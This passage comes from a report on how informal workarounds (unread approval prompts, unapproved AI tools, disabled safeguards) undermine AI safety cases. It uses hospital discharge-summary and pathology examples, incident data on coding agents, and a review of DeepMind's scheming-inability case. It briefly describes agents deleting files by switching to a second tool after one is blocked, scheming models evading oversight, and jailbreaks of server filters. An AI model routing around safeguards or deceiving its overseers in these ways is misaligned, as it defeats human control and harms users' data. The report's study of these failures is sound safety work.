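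This decline fits the idea that people tire of prompts, but fatigue cannot be the main explanation, because about five out of six dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Part of the reason may be that the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose. A developer with a live database at stake might be more careful. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people behave better. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product, and the 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often working developers catch dangerous commands.

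A prompt can also be too obscure to judge. It may show a short command to run a script but not what the script will do to the developer's files, so even a developer who reads the whole prompt may learn nothing useful from it.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Most came from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs.

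The researchers looked for causes in the AI model, in the software that carries out its actions, and in the user's review. A report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 reports, the software to 218, and user review to 105. Of those 105, automatic approval was a factor in 80 and an uninformative prompt in 31.

People may turn off a protection because it blocks a task they want done. In one case, a user wanted an agent to clean up duplicate files, but a setting prevented the agent from deleting anything. The user turned the setting off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Many hospital workarounds also begin when a protection blocks a task.

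These reports cannot show how often people approve actions automatically, or how often harm follows. To calculate a rate, the researchers would need to know how many sessions took place and how many went wrong. People do not report sessions in which nothing happened, and they cannot report damage they never notice. They may not bother to report losing a file they can restore in a minute, but they are more likely to post on social media about a wiped hard drive. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused any demonstrated harm.

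The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, and Anthropic found that 25% of sessions start with prompts off. These similar percentages don't show whether switching off the prompts affects the risk, because the 28% is a share of problem reports about many products over two years, while the 25% is a share of all interactive sessions with one product in 2026. Some reports may also leave out whether the prompts were on. A fair comparison would require following sessions with and without prompts, on similar tasks, and counting the harm in each.

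The reports are more useful for understanding how safeguards fail. They show that a person who approves every prompt often removes the last check after other protections have failed. An agent blocked from deleting a file with one tool can sometimes delete it with another, and the approval prompt for the second tool may look routine.

### Responses to unapproved tools

The Australian organisations had tried several responses, usually in combination. Many gave staff an approved substitute, and some restricted public tools only once the substitute was available. Participants widely believed that this reduced shadow AI, and one argued that employees who lack tools will find a way to get them. Use of public tools continued, so substitution was incomplete, but the size of any reduction is unknown because Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues report no counts of use before and after a substitute arrived.

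More organisations monitored public AI tools than blocked them. Monitoring produces measurements, such as the 1,300 alerts in a month, and one organisation found from its logs that large numbers of documents were going into ChatGPT. Several organisations talked to staff about what they found, for example by pointing out that the approved tool already had the feature staff wanted. Similar feedback on barcode scanning worked in London hospitals, but the Australian study has no comparison group to show whether these conversations changed anyone's behaviour.

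Participants disagreed about blocking AI tools. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was the only system that every organisation had blocked, on government advice. Many participants thought that wider bans would push staff onto their own phones and computers, where the organisation could not see what they did or talk to them about it. Network filters also cannot stop someone from photographing a screen.

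This prediction is plausible, but nobody in the study had measured it. An organisation's logs don't record use on personal devices. The one organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked it early, which could mean that blocking worked or that its staff had moved to their phones. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a mathematical model of workplace AI in which bans left nearly as much risk as the baseline measures. The model's results depend on what its designers assumed about employees, so they don't show how real employees respond to a ban.

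Other organisations used gentler measures, including warning screens about sensitive data, mandatory training and secure areas for experiments. Similarly, when the detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything. The evaluation tested whether the detector could find agents, but not whether users stopped running them after seeing the notice.

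### Responses to unread prompts

Software companies have mainly tried to reduce the number of permission prompts. In a confined workspace, the operating system limits which files an agent can change and cuts off its network access by default. The agent can work within those limits without asking. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this reduced prompts by 84%.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not safety. A confined workspace protects files outside it even when the developer is not paying attention, much as single-dose packaging protects a patient when the nurse does not scan, but files inside the workspace remain exposed. Fewer prompts might also lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but the figure does not show whether they do.

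Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which an AI tool's confinement did not suit the work, for example because it blocked a test or prevented a program from being built. Some products then offer to run the failed command outside the confined workspace, and users who keep seeing this offer may turn confinement off altogether.

Experienced developers have partly replaced approving each action with supervising the agent. In Anthropic's usage data, they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This could be a better use of their attention, or they could be stepping in after the damage is done. The data do not show which is more common.

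Another response is to let a second AI model decide which actions to allow. Anthropic's "auto mode" checks each risky action against what the user asked for and blocks those that look dangerous or unauthorised. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding their review to the automatic check would have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

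Commands that researchers design to look dangerous may be easier to catch than real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic concedes that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

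Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to normal work than the experiment was, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

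Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because only users know what they want. Anthropic's analysis of its own failures partly supports this. In most of the misses it examined, the automatic reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The testers, by contrast, had the authority to refuse but seldom noticed the danger. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that no product they studied relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That argument has weakened since August 2026, when Anthropic began to make auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans, although the agent still returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The official procedure for these users is now to work without reading each prompt, with a different safeguard in place.

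Users could also make their decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually, a second relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

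The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but gave weaker protection. People with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who approved each action, and about 14 points less than the automatic reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the prompt appeared. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. Writing the rules also took time, so the total time people spent on permissions was not reliably lower.

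These participants supervised an imaginary day and had nothing of their own at stake. Yan also compared whole designs, so the study cannot show exactly why the rules did worse. It does show that people who get fewer prompts do not necessarily make better decisions about the ones they still get.

Zhong and colleagues propose making agents' mistakes reversible. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and prompts the user for permission mainly when the agent tries to access sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. Agents detected and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject.

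This design replaces many small approvals with one larger review at the end, when the user can see what the agent did to the files. Some actions, such as reading a password, cannot be undone, so YoloFS still asks the user before the agent accesses sensitive files. The tests measured how the software performed on set tasks, not whether a developer at the end of a workday would read the list of changes before accepting it.

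## Which safety arguments hold under informal use

Like the safeguards on coding agents, safety arguments differ in how much they depend on people using a system as prescribed. The table ranks the main kinds from least to most dependent.

| Argument | What users have to do | How informal use can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous ability | Almost nothing | Users connect the model to tools or other models that supply the missing ability |
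| Safeguards on the provider's servers block the harm | Stay with that provider's service | Users switch to another company's model or run one on their own computer |
| The model behaved well in tests | Give it tasks like those in the tests | Users give it tasks that nobody tested |
| Customers follow the terms, or a person reviews each output | Follow the rule every time, even when it costs them time | Users break the terms or skip the review |

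### Missing abilities

Clymer and colleagues (2024) compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the diamond is safe only because the robber is in jail, its safety depends on the guard staying awake, but if the robber is an infant, the guard makes no difference. Similarly, if a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, that risk does not depend on whether an employee has permission to use the model or reads its answers.

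Models can gain abilities after release. Clymer and colleagues cite chain-of-thought prompting as one example. Having models write out their reasoning before answering substantially increased what existing models could do. They also suggest that a group of AI systems might manage a dangerous task by sharing insights, even if none could do it alone.

Informal use makes such changes harder to follow. A red team can test a model with the tools it knows about, but employers' inventories miss some of the programs that engineers connect to their AI tools. The model's developer can watch for new techniques and withdraw the model if it becomes dangerous, but only while it controls the weights. Once it has published them, it cannot withdraw the copy on an engineer's laptop.

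An argument about a model's abilities can also contain a claim about people. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind concludes that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argues that a model would need some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to do this, and that Gemini lacks at least one of these. The stealth requirement assumes that ordinary oversight already stops less skilled people from causing severe harm.

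Six reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing this case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They found little support for the assumption about oversight beyond a short analogy with human employees, and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

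Both incidents show that a single bad change can get past ordinary checks without any stealth, although they were accidents and so do not show that a scheming model would succeed. Google DeepMind's argument is nominally about what the model can do, but it therefore depends on how carefully the company's staff check changes.

Barrett and colleagues could not establish which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The case covers "internal deployment", but it is unclear whether this includes all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It is also unclear whether Google used the case to decide on release or wrote it only as research.

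### Safeguards on the provider's servers

In the example from the 2025 misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, automatic filters check every request and response. They work whether or not an employer knows its staff are using the model. If an engineer at a water company uses the provider's public chatbot on a personal phone, the company loses its oversight, but the provider can still block a request for help with a weapon.

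A provider's filter offers no protection once the user moves to another model. An engineer at a water company whose harmless question about a toxic chemical keeps triggering the filter may try a rival chatbot, or download a model and run it without any filter. The first provider can still truthfully claim that its own service adds little risk. But if the water company claimed that its staff always work behind that provider's filters, that claim becomes false once the engineer switches.

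The provider also has to apply the filters on every route to its models, which Anthropic failed to do on its contractor platforms. A filter stops only what it is designed to detect, so one designed to detect weapons research will let through a medical letter with ten times the right dose.

Safeguards on the user's own computer, such as a confined workspace, are more exposed than server filters because the user can often switch them off. A control argument can use either kind, so a reviewer needs to know who can disable each safeguard.

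### Results from behavioural tests

An argument from test results does not require users to carry out any particular check, but their tasks have to resemble the tests.

Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks the company had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. The tests measured ability, but a developer who infers good behaviour from tests has the same difficulty applying the results to real use.

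In their 2024 paper, Clymer and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer widens a model's use in small steps and looks for failures at each one. This works best if the developer controls the steps. An employee who starts using a meeting-notes tool to summarise contracts widens its use without telling anyone.

The developer has no evidence on whether the tool summarises contracts well, but it can test this once it learns that people are using the tool this way. More testing cannot make up for a missing review, however, because it does not make anyone read the output.

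### Human review and terms of use

Claims about human review are the most vulnerable to informal workarounds because they depend on people doing a tedious job every time, often when they are busiest. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like human control but provide less and less of it. Under organisational pressure, reviewers start to confirm outputs instead of examining them.

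Even a careful reviewer may not see the information that matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says people can oversee an AI agent at several stages, for example by approving its plan, watching it work or inspecting the result. Someone who approves only the plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later action. The paper recommends measuring whether people detect problems and intervene well, because an approval button alone is not evidence that they do either.

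*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how a developer might replace a vague claim of this kind. Its worked example, a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, first adopts Google DeepMind's assumption that oversight designed for employees will work on an AI. The revised case drops this assumption because it contains no measurable quantity, and replaces it with a claim that the checks detect at least a specified level of attempts by a specified kind of adversary, without too many false alarms.

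The new claim is more useful because evidence could show it to be false. A hospital could similarly replace "a clinician checks each draft" with "clinicians catch at least a specified share of dosing errors on an ordinary working day."

Claims that customers follow the terms of use have the same weakness. A provider can make these claims less dependent on customers' good behaviour by enforcing some terms in software, for example by refusing to fine-tune a model on certain data.

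### An invented example: drafting discharge summaries

Suppose a company sells English hospitals an AI assistant that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's GP what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. The product, hospital and numbers in this example are invented.

The company tests 1,000 drafts for adult medical patients and finds a wrong drug or dose in 20 of them. In its safety case, it claims that a clinician will check each draft and catch 90% of these errors, which would leave errors in two drafts per 1,000. The hospital also writes a safety case, as England's rules require, and in it accepts responsibility for the check and adds a claim that staff will use only approved AI tools.

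Results from hospitals suggest that the clinician's check matters. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, doctors used AI-generated text for 57% of 384 discharges, TechTarget reports. In feedback on 100 of the drafts, they found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. They rated most unedited drafts as having no potential for harm.

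*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared doctors' and AI summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The AI summaries were similar in quality and had low harm scores, but they were more likely to contain errors. The researchers considered them viable after human review, so their conclusion depends on a review that a busy doctor might skip.

**Hurried approval.** At five o'clock, a doctor with nine patients waiting to go home approves nine drafts in four minutes. The claim that a clinician checks each draft is then false. If doctors approve half of all drafts this way and catch no errors in them, 11 drafts per thousand will go out with a wrong drug or dose, instead of two.

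A pilot at NYU Langone gives some reason to expect this. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, trainee doctors edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries than of physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI versions. The trainees may have trusted the text because it was well written, so lack of time may not be the only cause.

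The fault could lie in either safety case. Suppose the hospital discharges 80 patients a day and a proper check takes six minutes, so the checks need eight hours of doctors' time every day. If the rota doesn't include that time, the hospital's case was wrong before anyone used the assistant. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends setting a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions, which would have exposed the problem.

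The company is also at fault if the 90% in its safety case was a guess or came from a trial in which doctors had plenty of time. The company cannot set the hospital's rota, but it can state how many minutes per draft its claim assumes.

NHS England wants users of ambient scribes to do their checks soon enough for "a meaningful review", and Digital Health reports that clinicians remain fully responsible for the accuracy of records. A similar rule on responsibility for discharge summaries would clarify who is to blame for errors, but the doctor would still have no more than four minutes to check each summary.

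Even the time such a tool saves may depend on how much people check its output. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports significant reductions in doctors' burnout but only modest time savings. A hospital that expected to save hours might press its doctors to check less.

A patient speaks little English and no interpreter is available, so a nurse asks the assistant to translate the finished summary into Polish. The company tested only English drafts, so its results provide no evidence about the translation. The human check also fails if the doctor can't read Polish, however conscientious they are. NHS England anticipates this problem with scribes and suggests that someone who understands the language may need to check the translation.

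If the assistant accepts any typed request, the company should have foreseen that staff would ask for translations, and it could have blocked or tested them. The hospital knew its patients and its shortage of interpreters, so its safety case should have covered translation too. If the hospital had told the company that nurses were using the assistant to translate, the company would have had less excuse for leaving translation out of its own case.

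A hospital's approved assistant is slow one morning, so a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot on a personal phone and copies the answer into the record. This makes the hospital's claim that staff use only approved tools false. The maker's claims about the assistant itself may all still be true. The chatbot's provider may also be filtering requests as promised, but those filters will not check the patient's doses.

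The fault therefore lies mainly in the hospital's safety case, if it assumed that a policy would keep staff from using other tools. The maker may be to blame for the slow assistant, but the hospital is responsible for providing a safe way to work when it fails. SSLMCs, which advises GP practices, summarises NHS England's 2025 position on scribes similarly, saying that the organisation that deploys a non-compliant tool or the individual clinician is liable for it.

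The three practices also leave different records. A hurried approval looks the same on record as a proper one. The translation request may appear in the assistant's log, where someone could notice it. The hospital's log will not show the use of the chatbot, so a GP who later questions the summary may wrongly blame the approved assistant.

### Do cases about hostile users already cover this?

Developers of the most capable models could object that they already plan for much worse behaviour than informal workarounds. Their safety cases assume that some users want to cause mass harm and will spend weeks attacking the safeguards. A safeguard that withstands those users should also withstand a tired doctor taking a shortcut.

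The objection is largely right for filters on the provider's servers. In the 2025 misuse case, the developer hires skilled red team members and pays them large sums for getting past the safeguards. An employee who rewords a blocked question is a much weaker opponent. The case also accounts for some well-meaning users, who may discover and share jailbreaks that someone dangerous then uses.

The safety case does not cover ordinary shortcuts. The developer claims only that the assistant adds little risk of one class of large-scale harm, and that the only serious way it could cause this harm is by helping novices in a particular way. A wrong dose in a discharge summary falls outside that claim. Clymer and colleagues also concede that their method is difficult to justify where a few requests can do significant harm, and a single request can produce a dangerous summary.

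The developer in the example hardly relies on human reviewers. The filters block requests automatically, and a person reviews only the most serious incidents before reporting the user to the authorities. The safety argument would therefore be only slightly weaker without reviewers. This strength of the design does not help a hospital whose argument relies on doctors reading every draft, and attacking the filters cannot show whether the doctors read them.

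Missing records are a problem for a similar reason. The developer logs suspicious requests and bans users who keep making them. A red team can test whether this works on the developer's own service, but the test does not cover an employee who has moved to a different model.

The case also includes a claim that the model will behave in deployment as it did in the tests. The supporting argument assumes that the two settings differ little, and considers only threats such as data poisoning and a model that fakes good behaviour. This may be reasonable for requests about weapons, which the red team has tried in many forms, but it provides no evidence about a nurse's use of the model to translate into Polish, which nobody has tested.

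The developer argues that the safeguards will stay in place, citing its own procedures and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. This argument doesn't cover employees who switch a safeguard off for convenience or by mistake.

Many ordinary mistakes are too small to belong in an argument about catastrophe, so the existing cases can leave them to a separate safety case. But Barrett and colleagues conclude from their own risk analysis that "mundane unreliability" could also cause severe harm, because Google might use a model in systems that much of the world depends on. They do not estimate how likely this is.

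### How far the hospital comparison goes

The nurses in the barcode studies were trained, logged in under their own names, and repeated one short task with a written procedure. AI users range from specialists to the general public, and they may use the same chatbot for a letter, a calculation and a piece of code within an hour. These tasks often have no written procedure, so an observer could not tell what counts as a workaround. The Dutch finding that 62.7% of doses involved a workaround therefore does not help estimate the share of AI drafts that people leave unread.

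Workarounds could be more or less common with AI than they were with the nurses' scans. A scan takes seconds, whereas checking a summary against a patient's notes takes minutes, so skipping the check saves more time. But a doctor may write only a few summaries a day and take more care over each. The nurses used workarounds despite their training and professional accountability, so it is risky to assume that anonymous users will follow a provider's terms. However, many of those nurses were under more pressure than a typical office worker.

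An approved AI tool can enforce more than a bedside barcode scanner because it handles both the request and the response, while the scanner cannot tell who is in the bed. The tool can refuse to translate, or hold back a summary until a doctor has entered each dose separately. The provider can also run checks on its own servers, where users cannot access them. These measures do not work if the user opens a different tool, and they cannot make anyone think about what is on the screen.

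The hospital research applies to AI mainly as an explanation of why people depart from procedures. Obstacles, time pressure and a lack of visible harm also appear in the accounts of shadow AI and unread approval prompts. A developer can use these causes to decide which claims to test first, but needs its own measurements to find out how often those claims are false.

No published study appears to have measured how often workarounds invalidate an AI safety case. The nearest evidence is about whether safety cases exist at all. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, reports on freedom of information requests sent to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025. Of these, 178 reported 14,747 digital health products in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Among the products with data on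 safety assurance, 70.1% had no documented safety case from either the manufacturer or the organisation, and 17.3% had one from each.

These figures cover digital products in general, not just AI, and measure missing documents rather than workarounds. Some organisations may have assessed a product and lost the paperwork. Still, for most of these products, nobody could check whether what staff do matches what the safety case assumed, because there was no documented case.

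A follow-up study, which BMJ Group described in August 2026, found that the organisations had on average about one full-time clinical safety officer, the clinician responsible for these assessments. A typical NHS trust in the original study used 49 digital products, so one full-time officer would have about one working day every ten weeks for each. The time available is probably less, since most of the officers had other duties.

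## Checking deployment assumptions after release

A clinical safety officer who has one working day per product every ten weeks has no time to watch doctors read AI drafts. The officer could still check a weekly figure from the software's log if the hospital had already decided which figure would count against its safety case.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires this kind of measurement. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to respond.

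Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators give earlier warning, such as a backup system switching on more often than expected. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone. For the invented discharge-summary assistant, the number of patients harmed by a wrong dose would be a lagging indicator, and a slow one, because a GP might take weeks to notice the mistake.

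### A worked indicator

The assistant's safety case assumes that 20 drafts per thousand contain a wrong drug or dose and that clinicians catch 90% of these errors. The hospital, which is responsible for this check, could test its side of the argument in five steps:

1. Write the assumption as a claim that data could contradict. "A clinician checks each draft" becomes "clinicians approve no more than 5% of drafts unread".
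2. Choose an indicator. The software logs when a doctor opens and approves a draft. At 300 words a minute, a 450-word draft takes 90 seconds to read, so the hospital counts drafts that doctors approve in less time than their length requires.
3. Set the value at which the claim fails, in this case 5% of a week's drafts.
4. Name the person who acts, such as the clinical safety officer.
5. Decide in advance what to restrict while that person investigates.

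The 5% threshold should come from the safety case, not from what doctors currently achieve. If doctors catch 90% of errors in the drafts they read and none in the others, the number of faulty summaries per thousand is 2 + 18*s*, where *s* is the share approved unread. If the hospital's safety case allows three per thousand, *s* can be at most 1/18, or about 5.6%.

The hospital also has to allow for chance. With 80 discharges a day, it produces 560 drafts a week. If the true share of fast approvals were 4%, the weekly figure would still exceed 5% about one week in ten. The officer might therefore check the log after one week above 5% and treat the claim as false after two in a row.

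For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues list restrictions that range from lower speeds to keeping the whole fleet off the road. The hospital could start with the wards that cross the threshold, where the assistant could leave the drug list blank so that doctors have to fill it in from the notes. But this adds work at the end of the day, and doctors who lose that feature may turn to a chatbot on their phones. Having a pharmacist check the drafts in the meantime would cost more but give doctors less reason to use a chatbot.

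### How doctors could meet the target without reading

The time between opening a draft and approving it doesn't reliably show whether a doctor has read it. A doctor can open a draft, talk on the phone for two minutes and click "approve", or open nine drafts at once and approve them all when enough time has passed. If managers circulated the names of fast approvers, more doctors would probably learn to wait. The indicator can also miss a careful review, for example when a doctor reads a printed copy before opening the draft on screen.

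In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish what an assessor measured from the more useful claim the assessor wants to infer from it. Here, the assessor measured that a draft stayed open for two minutes and wants to infer that a doctor checked it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how strongly the evidence also supports the opposite claim. A ten-second approval is strong evidence that nobody read a 450-word draft, but a two-minute approval is only weak evidence that somebody did, because a doctor who left the draft open while on the phone would produce the same log entry. The hospital should therefore worry if a high share of approvals are fast, but a low share should reassure it only a little.

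A log of doctors' corrections could serve as a second indicator. If drafts contain 20 drug errors per thousand and doctors catch 90% of them, the log should show about 18 corrections per thousand drafts. If it shows six, either the drafts have improved or doctors are missing errors. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of an AI tool for prostate biopsies, also recommends recording whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's output, and why.

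The hospital could also have a pharmacist recheck approved drafts to measure directly how many errors get past the doctors. In 500 drafts, the pharmacist would expect to find one error if the safety case is right, and five or six if doctors approve half of the drafts unread. At six minutes a draft, this would take 50 hours. Rechecking 50 drafts would take five hours, but the pharmacist would probably find no errors in either case.

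Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If harm occurs and no indicator has crossed its threshold, the indicators are inadequate. So if a GP reports a wrong dose in a week when fast approvals were at 2%, the officer should correct the summary and also look for problems that the fast-approval rate doesn't measure.

### Dynamic safety cases

An indicator is of little use if nobody reopens the safety case when the indicator crosses its threshold. A dynamic safety case links its claims to current data, and its argument is revised as the data change. Cârlan and colleagues introduced this approach to frontier AI in 2024.

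The 2025 misuse case by Clymer and colleagues has some of the same features. After release, the red team keeps looking for ways past the safeguards and monitors black markets and social media for new jailbreaks. The developer has to repair the safeguards, or in extreme cases restrict access, before the estimated risk passes a set threshold.

Google DeepMind makes a looser commitment in its policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework. Its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends the company for including this but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without a stated threshold, a developer under pressure can always decide that the latest finding doesn't require one.

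In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes to automate much of the work. Each part of an AI system carries a machine-readable record of a safety property, its measured value, the evidence, and the context in which the value holds. Software combines the records and blocks a release that does not meet the developer's policy. In Zhao's example, the context consists of the model's architecture, the dataset and a software version. A hospital could add "English only" to the context and have the software refuse other languages, but no field in the record can establish that a doctor read the draft.

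Lee and colleagues warn of other difficulties, including too much incoming data, a lack of common standards, and the problem of automatically revising an argument when an AI system's behaviour changes. A hospital trust with 49 digital products and five indicators for each, for example, would have 245 figures to check every week. It would have to monitor only the few assumptions whose failure would do the most harm.

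### Defeaters and the Google DeepMind review

Indicators cover only the claims that somebody thought to doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby make the search for doubts a formal part of Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and reviewing safety cases. They call a reason why part of the argument may fail a "defeater". For example, "Nurses use the assistant to translate summaries" would be a defeater for the claim that the company's tests cover actual use. Anyone can attach a defeater to any claim, and the team writing the safety case must then refute it with evidence or accept it as a residual risk. The team keeps refuted defeaters on file so that later reviewers can see which doubts it considered.

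Experience in aviation suggests that doubts about the setting deserve this effort. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident was caused by engineers failing to check that the software met its safety requirements. The failures came from requirements that did not address a hazard. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not properly addressed the danger from a single faulty sensor.

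*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which Bloomfield co-wrote, applies Assurance 2.0 to the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers asked who would use the model and also wanted a description of the whole system around it. Google DeepMind's paper did not contain one, so the reviewers drew up their own, with 11 components. These include the person who sets the task, the person who reviews the work, the model's memory and tools, the access rules, the monitors and the logs. Google DeepMind had tested only one of the 11, the language model itself.

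Google DeepMind had named several defeaters of its own, some about human oversight, but expected the argument to hold in the near future. The reviewers object that the company neither estimated these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They add that an AI system may produce more work than people can realistically review.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also criticises how DeepMind decided when the safety case would expire. The case covers "immediate successors" of the tested models for four months, but no measurable criterion supports this period. Meanwhile, DeepMind's engineers are trying to give the next model some of the abilities that, according to the safety case, the current one lacks, because those abilities also make it more useful. The reviewers would instead define events that require a reassessment, such as a model update or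 a wider deployment, and state which model versions and settings the case covers. An expiry date does little to protect against changes in use. If a new team starts using the model on the second day, the four-month limit will not prompt anyone to reconsider the argument as a rule about new teams would.

### Separate cases for the developer and the hospital

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the developer of a general-purpose model usually cannot know where people will use it, so the companies that build products on it have to analyse the hazards. Even the maker of a narrow medical product has a similar problem, because each hospital installs the product differently.

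The Paige Prostate Suite marks suspected cancer on images of prostate biopsies and grades it. After the system had received regulatory approval in the UK, Jia, Verrill and colleagues wrote a second safety case, based on its use at one NHS trust, in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025). Two of the seven worked for Paige, the developer, during the project. The team mapped the route from biopsy to diagnosis and asked what would happen if the system's output was missing, wrong or late. They identified eight hazards and compared them with the developer's list.

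The team replaced the developer's single general entry for wrong grading or measurement with four specific hazards. One arose because the hospital used two of Paige's tools in sequence. The other three concerned an overlay that shows all the suspicious tissue on a slide, a feature the US-approved version did not have.

The hospital had also introduced a risk of its own. It withheld patients' identities from the system, so staff had to remove them and match the results to patients afterwards. A mismatch could give one patient another's result. The hospital's IT specialists reduced this risk with a unique link for each patient, which the team judged roughly offset it. Paige could hardly have included this risk in its own safety case, because it came from a local privacy rule.

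For seven of the eight hazards, the safety case lists an instruction that pathologists should make the final decision. Jia and colleagues concede that they could not fully evaluate how well pathologists and the system work together. They discuss how this collaboration could go wrong for one hazard, in which the system correctly reports cancer on a slide but points to a harmless spot. In an earlier study, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign after the system did this. The overlay now makes such a mistake less likely, and the team rated the severity as negligible, but said the rating would have to change if pathologists gradually stopped searching the rest of the tissue.

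That condition is a deployment assumption with a stated way to fail, which most safety cases don't provide. It still has no indicator, threshold or named person. Jia and colleagues leave designing a monitoring system to future work, and their diagram marks the evidence for the most detailed claims as still to be developed.

The system hides its output until the pathologist clicks an "AI button", which is meant to encourage an independent opinion. As an indicator, a hospital could count how often pathologists click the button before they have looked at the slides. As with fast approvals, a high figure would be more informative than a low one.

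*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes the phased introduction of an AI system at three NHS centres. In one phase, pathologists had to record their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. After they saw it, the diagnosis or grade changed for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and five of these changes could have affected treatment.

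This phase gave the hospitals a record of what pathologists thought without the AI, although expecting its output could change their behaviour. One pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign, and expected the AI to flag it. The AI did, and the final diagnosis was low-grade cancer. The pathologist would have ordered a further test even without the AI, so the diagnosis was only partly due to it.

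In the last phase, pathologists could look at the AI's output whenever they liked. The study judged the AI against the final diagnosis, which the pathologist made with the AI's help. If both missed a cancer, the study would count the case as a correct negative. Growing reliance on the AI would be hardest to detect in this phase, which is also the closest to routine use.

The third centre completed only 11 cases with separate diagnoses because the data entry and compulsory second opinions took too long. Monitoring can itself get in the way of work, and a busy department may drop it first.

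Paige and the hospital therefore need to share information for their two safety cases. Paige can test its software and record when pathologists click the button, while the hospital can see how its staff work and which patients later turn out to have cancer. If one hospital found that its pathologists had stopped searching the slides, Paige would need to know, because the same might be happening at its other customers.

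### Staged release in Utah

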